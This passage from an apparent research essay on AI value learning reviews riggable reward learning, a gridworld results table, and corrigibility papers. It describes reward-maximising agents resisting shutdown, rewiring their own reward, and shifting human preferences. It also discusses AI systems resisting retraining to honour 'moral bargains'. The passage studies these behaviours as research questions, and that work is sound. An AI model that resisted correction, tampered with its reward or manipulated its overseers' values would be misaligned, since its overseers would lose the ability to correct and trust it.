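Riggable learning can also make an agent choose an option that is worse on every reward function it is considering. Suppose asking the mother now costs one point on both reward functions. Asking her is worth 9 on the banker's reward and 0 on the doctor's, while asking the father is worth 10 and 1. The child still asks the mother, because her answer means being scored 9 as a banker, while the father's would mean being scored 1 as a doctor. Armstrong and colleagues prove that unriggable learning never leads to such a choice, and that the reward functions of any riggable process can be reassigned so that it does.

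### Asking too much and too little

The researchers tested the example in a small simulated world. An agent could collect money, worth 10 if the right career was banker, or a stethoscope, worth 1 if it was doctor. Each step reduced its score by 0.1. The father stood closer than the mother. The researchers treated the mother's answer as correct. They compared an ordinary agent with a "counterfactual" one, which used the answer it would have heard under a fixed policy of going straight to the mother. The table gives the value of the best policy each agent learned.

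| What the agent knows about the parents' answers | What the ordinary agent does | Its score by its own reckoning | Its score by the mother's answer | Counterfactual agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The mother will say "banker", the father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both will say "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations are equally likely | Asks the father, then follows his answer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
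| They agree, and either answer is equally likely | Asks the father, then follows his answer | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the ordinary agent wastes time asking a question whose answer it already knows, because its reward function changes only when it hears the answer. In the second row, it avoids asking for the same reason, since it can count half of the banker's reward until someone tells it to become a doctor.

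The counterfactual agent shows how to make any learning process uninfluenceable. Armstrong and colleagues compare three instructions for an agent. If it must maximise the reward that someone wrote in an envelope an hour ago, it cannot affect what the envelope contains. If it must maximise whatever reward the envelope will contain in an hour, it can write the contents itself. If it must maximise the reward that the envelope would have contained had nobody switched the agent on, it gains nothing by writing the contents.

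The drawback is that people have to specify the process in advance. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that if humans can modify a learning process while it runs, it will almost certainly be riggable. That is awkward for developers who expect to refine a system's values in ways they can't yet describe. A bargain over a complete plan has the same limitation.

Moral delegates would behave differently from this agent, because each scores outcomes by its own theory and gains nothing if the agent adopts an easier one. When asking the mother loses a point, a banker delegate and a doctor delegate would both vote to ask the father. They agree only because each reward in the example stays the same whatever career the child pursues. If the parent's answer determined the career, the delegates would disagree about which parent to ask. An agent that maximises expected choiceworthiness also has no reason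 to rig its learning if it updates by the ordinary rules of probability on facts it cannot alter. If it can shift its own credences and scores itself by whatever it later believes, it has the same incentive as the child to rig its learning.

### Accepting a change of values

An agent that judges everything by its present values has a reason to stop anyone from changing them. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves related results about an ideal agent that maximises its expected reward. The agent gets no further reward after shutdown, so it will resist shutdown whenever it expects more reward from continuing. If it can rewire itself to receive a fixed high reward for ever, it will do that instead of its task. The third result is that if the agent can reach a valuable enough resource only through a catastrophic state, its best policy will lead into that state almost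 every time.

Other researchers have tried to build goals without these incentives. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes a way to alter a goal so that the agent accepts updates to it and has no incentive to modify the goal or its evaluation. The paper argues that training on the altered rewards would probably encourage this behaviour even in a system that doesn't pursue a single goal. But it also finds that when an agent has a rich enough set of actions, only a nonconsequentialist goal (one that doesn't judge actions purely by their outcomes) can rule out tampering even if the agent has learned it slightly wrongly. A delegate for utilitarianism judges actions purely by their outcomes, so it would have an incentive to keep its influence.

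The people who supply the values can change too. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) argues that training methods usually treat human preferences as fixed, and so may reward a system for shifting those preferences in ways people wouldn't want. It compares eight definitions of alignment that allow for changing preferences. Each either risks undesirable influence or makes the system too cautious, and the paper suggests that there may be no straightforward solution. Adjusting how far ahead a system plans may partly reduce the influence. Pettigrew's weighting of past, present and future selves also addresses whose values should count, but it doesn't cover a machine whose reward depends on the answer.

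An AI system may resist retraining simply because it expects to achieve less of what it now values if someone changes it. It is keeping a moral bargain only if it gave one ethical theory something in return for a promise to another, and resists because that promise is still outstanding. In Priorities, an agent that has bought 100 D could insist on buying F for this reason. An agent that was certain of theory 2 from the start would also insist on buying F, but it would have no promise to keep.

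The closest designs that use bargaining are Critch's machine, which serves several people, and Demski's updateless agent, which chooses policies by bargaining among hypotheses about human values. Neither has a rule for what to do if the developer later decides that the weights themselves were wrong.

By analogy with Priorities, such a rule would affect what the system's delegates could agree on beforehand. Suppose a developer might reset the system's credences between the two purchases, and any reset cancels earlier deals. Theory 2's delegate would still give up its E at time 1 unless a reset was very likely, as it would if deals lapsed when an agent changed her mind. A system that accepts occasional corrections could therefore keep most of the gains from trade. It would lose them if its developers almost always retrained it between the two purchases, unless they honoured its outstanding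 deals when setting the new weights.
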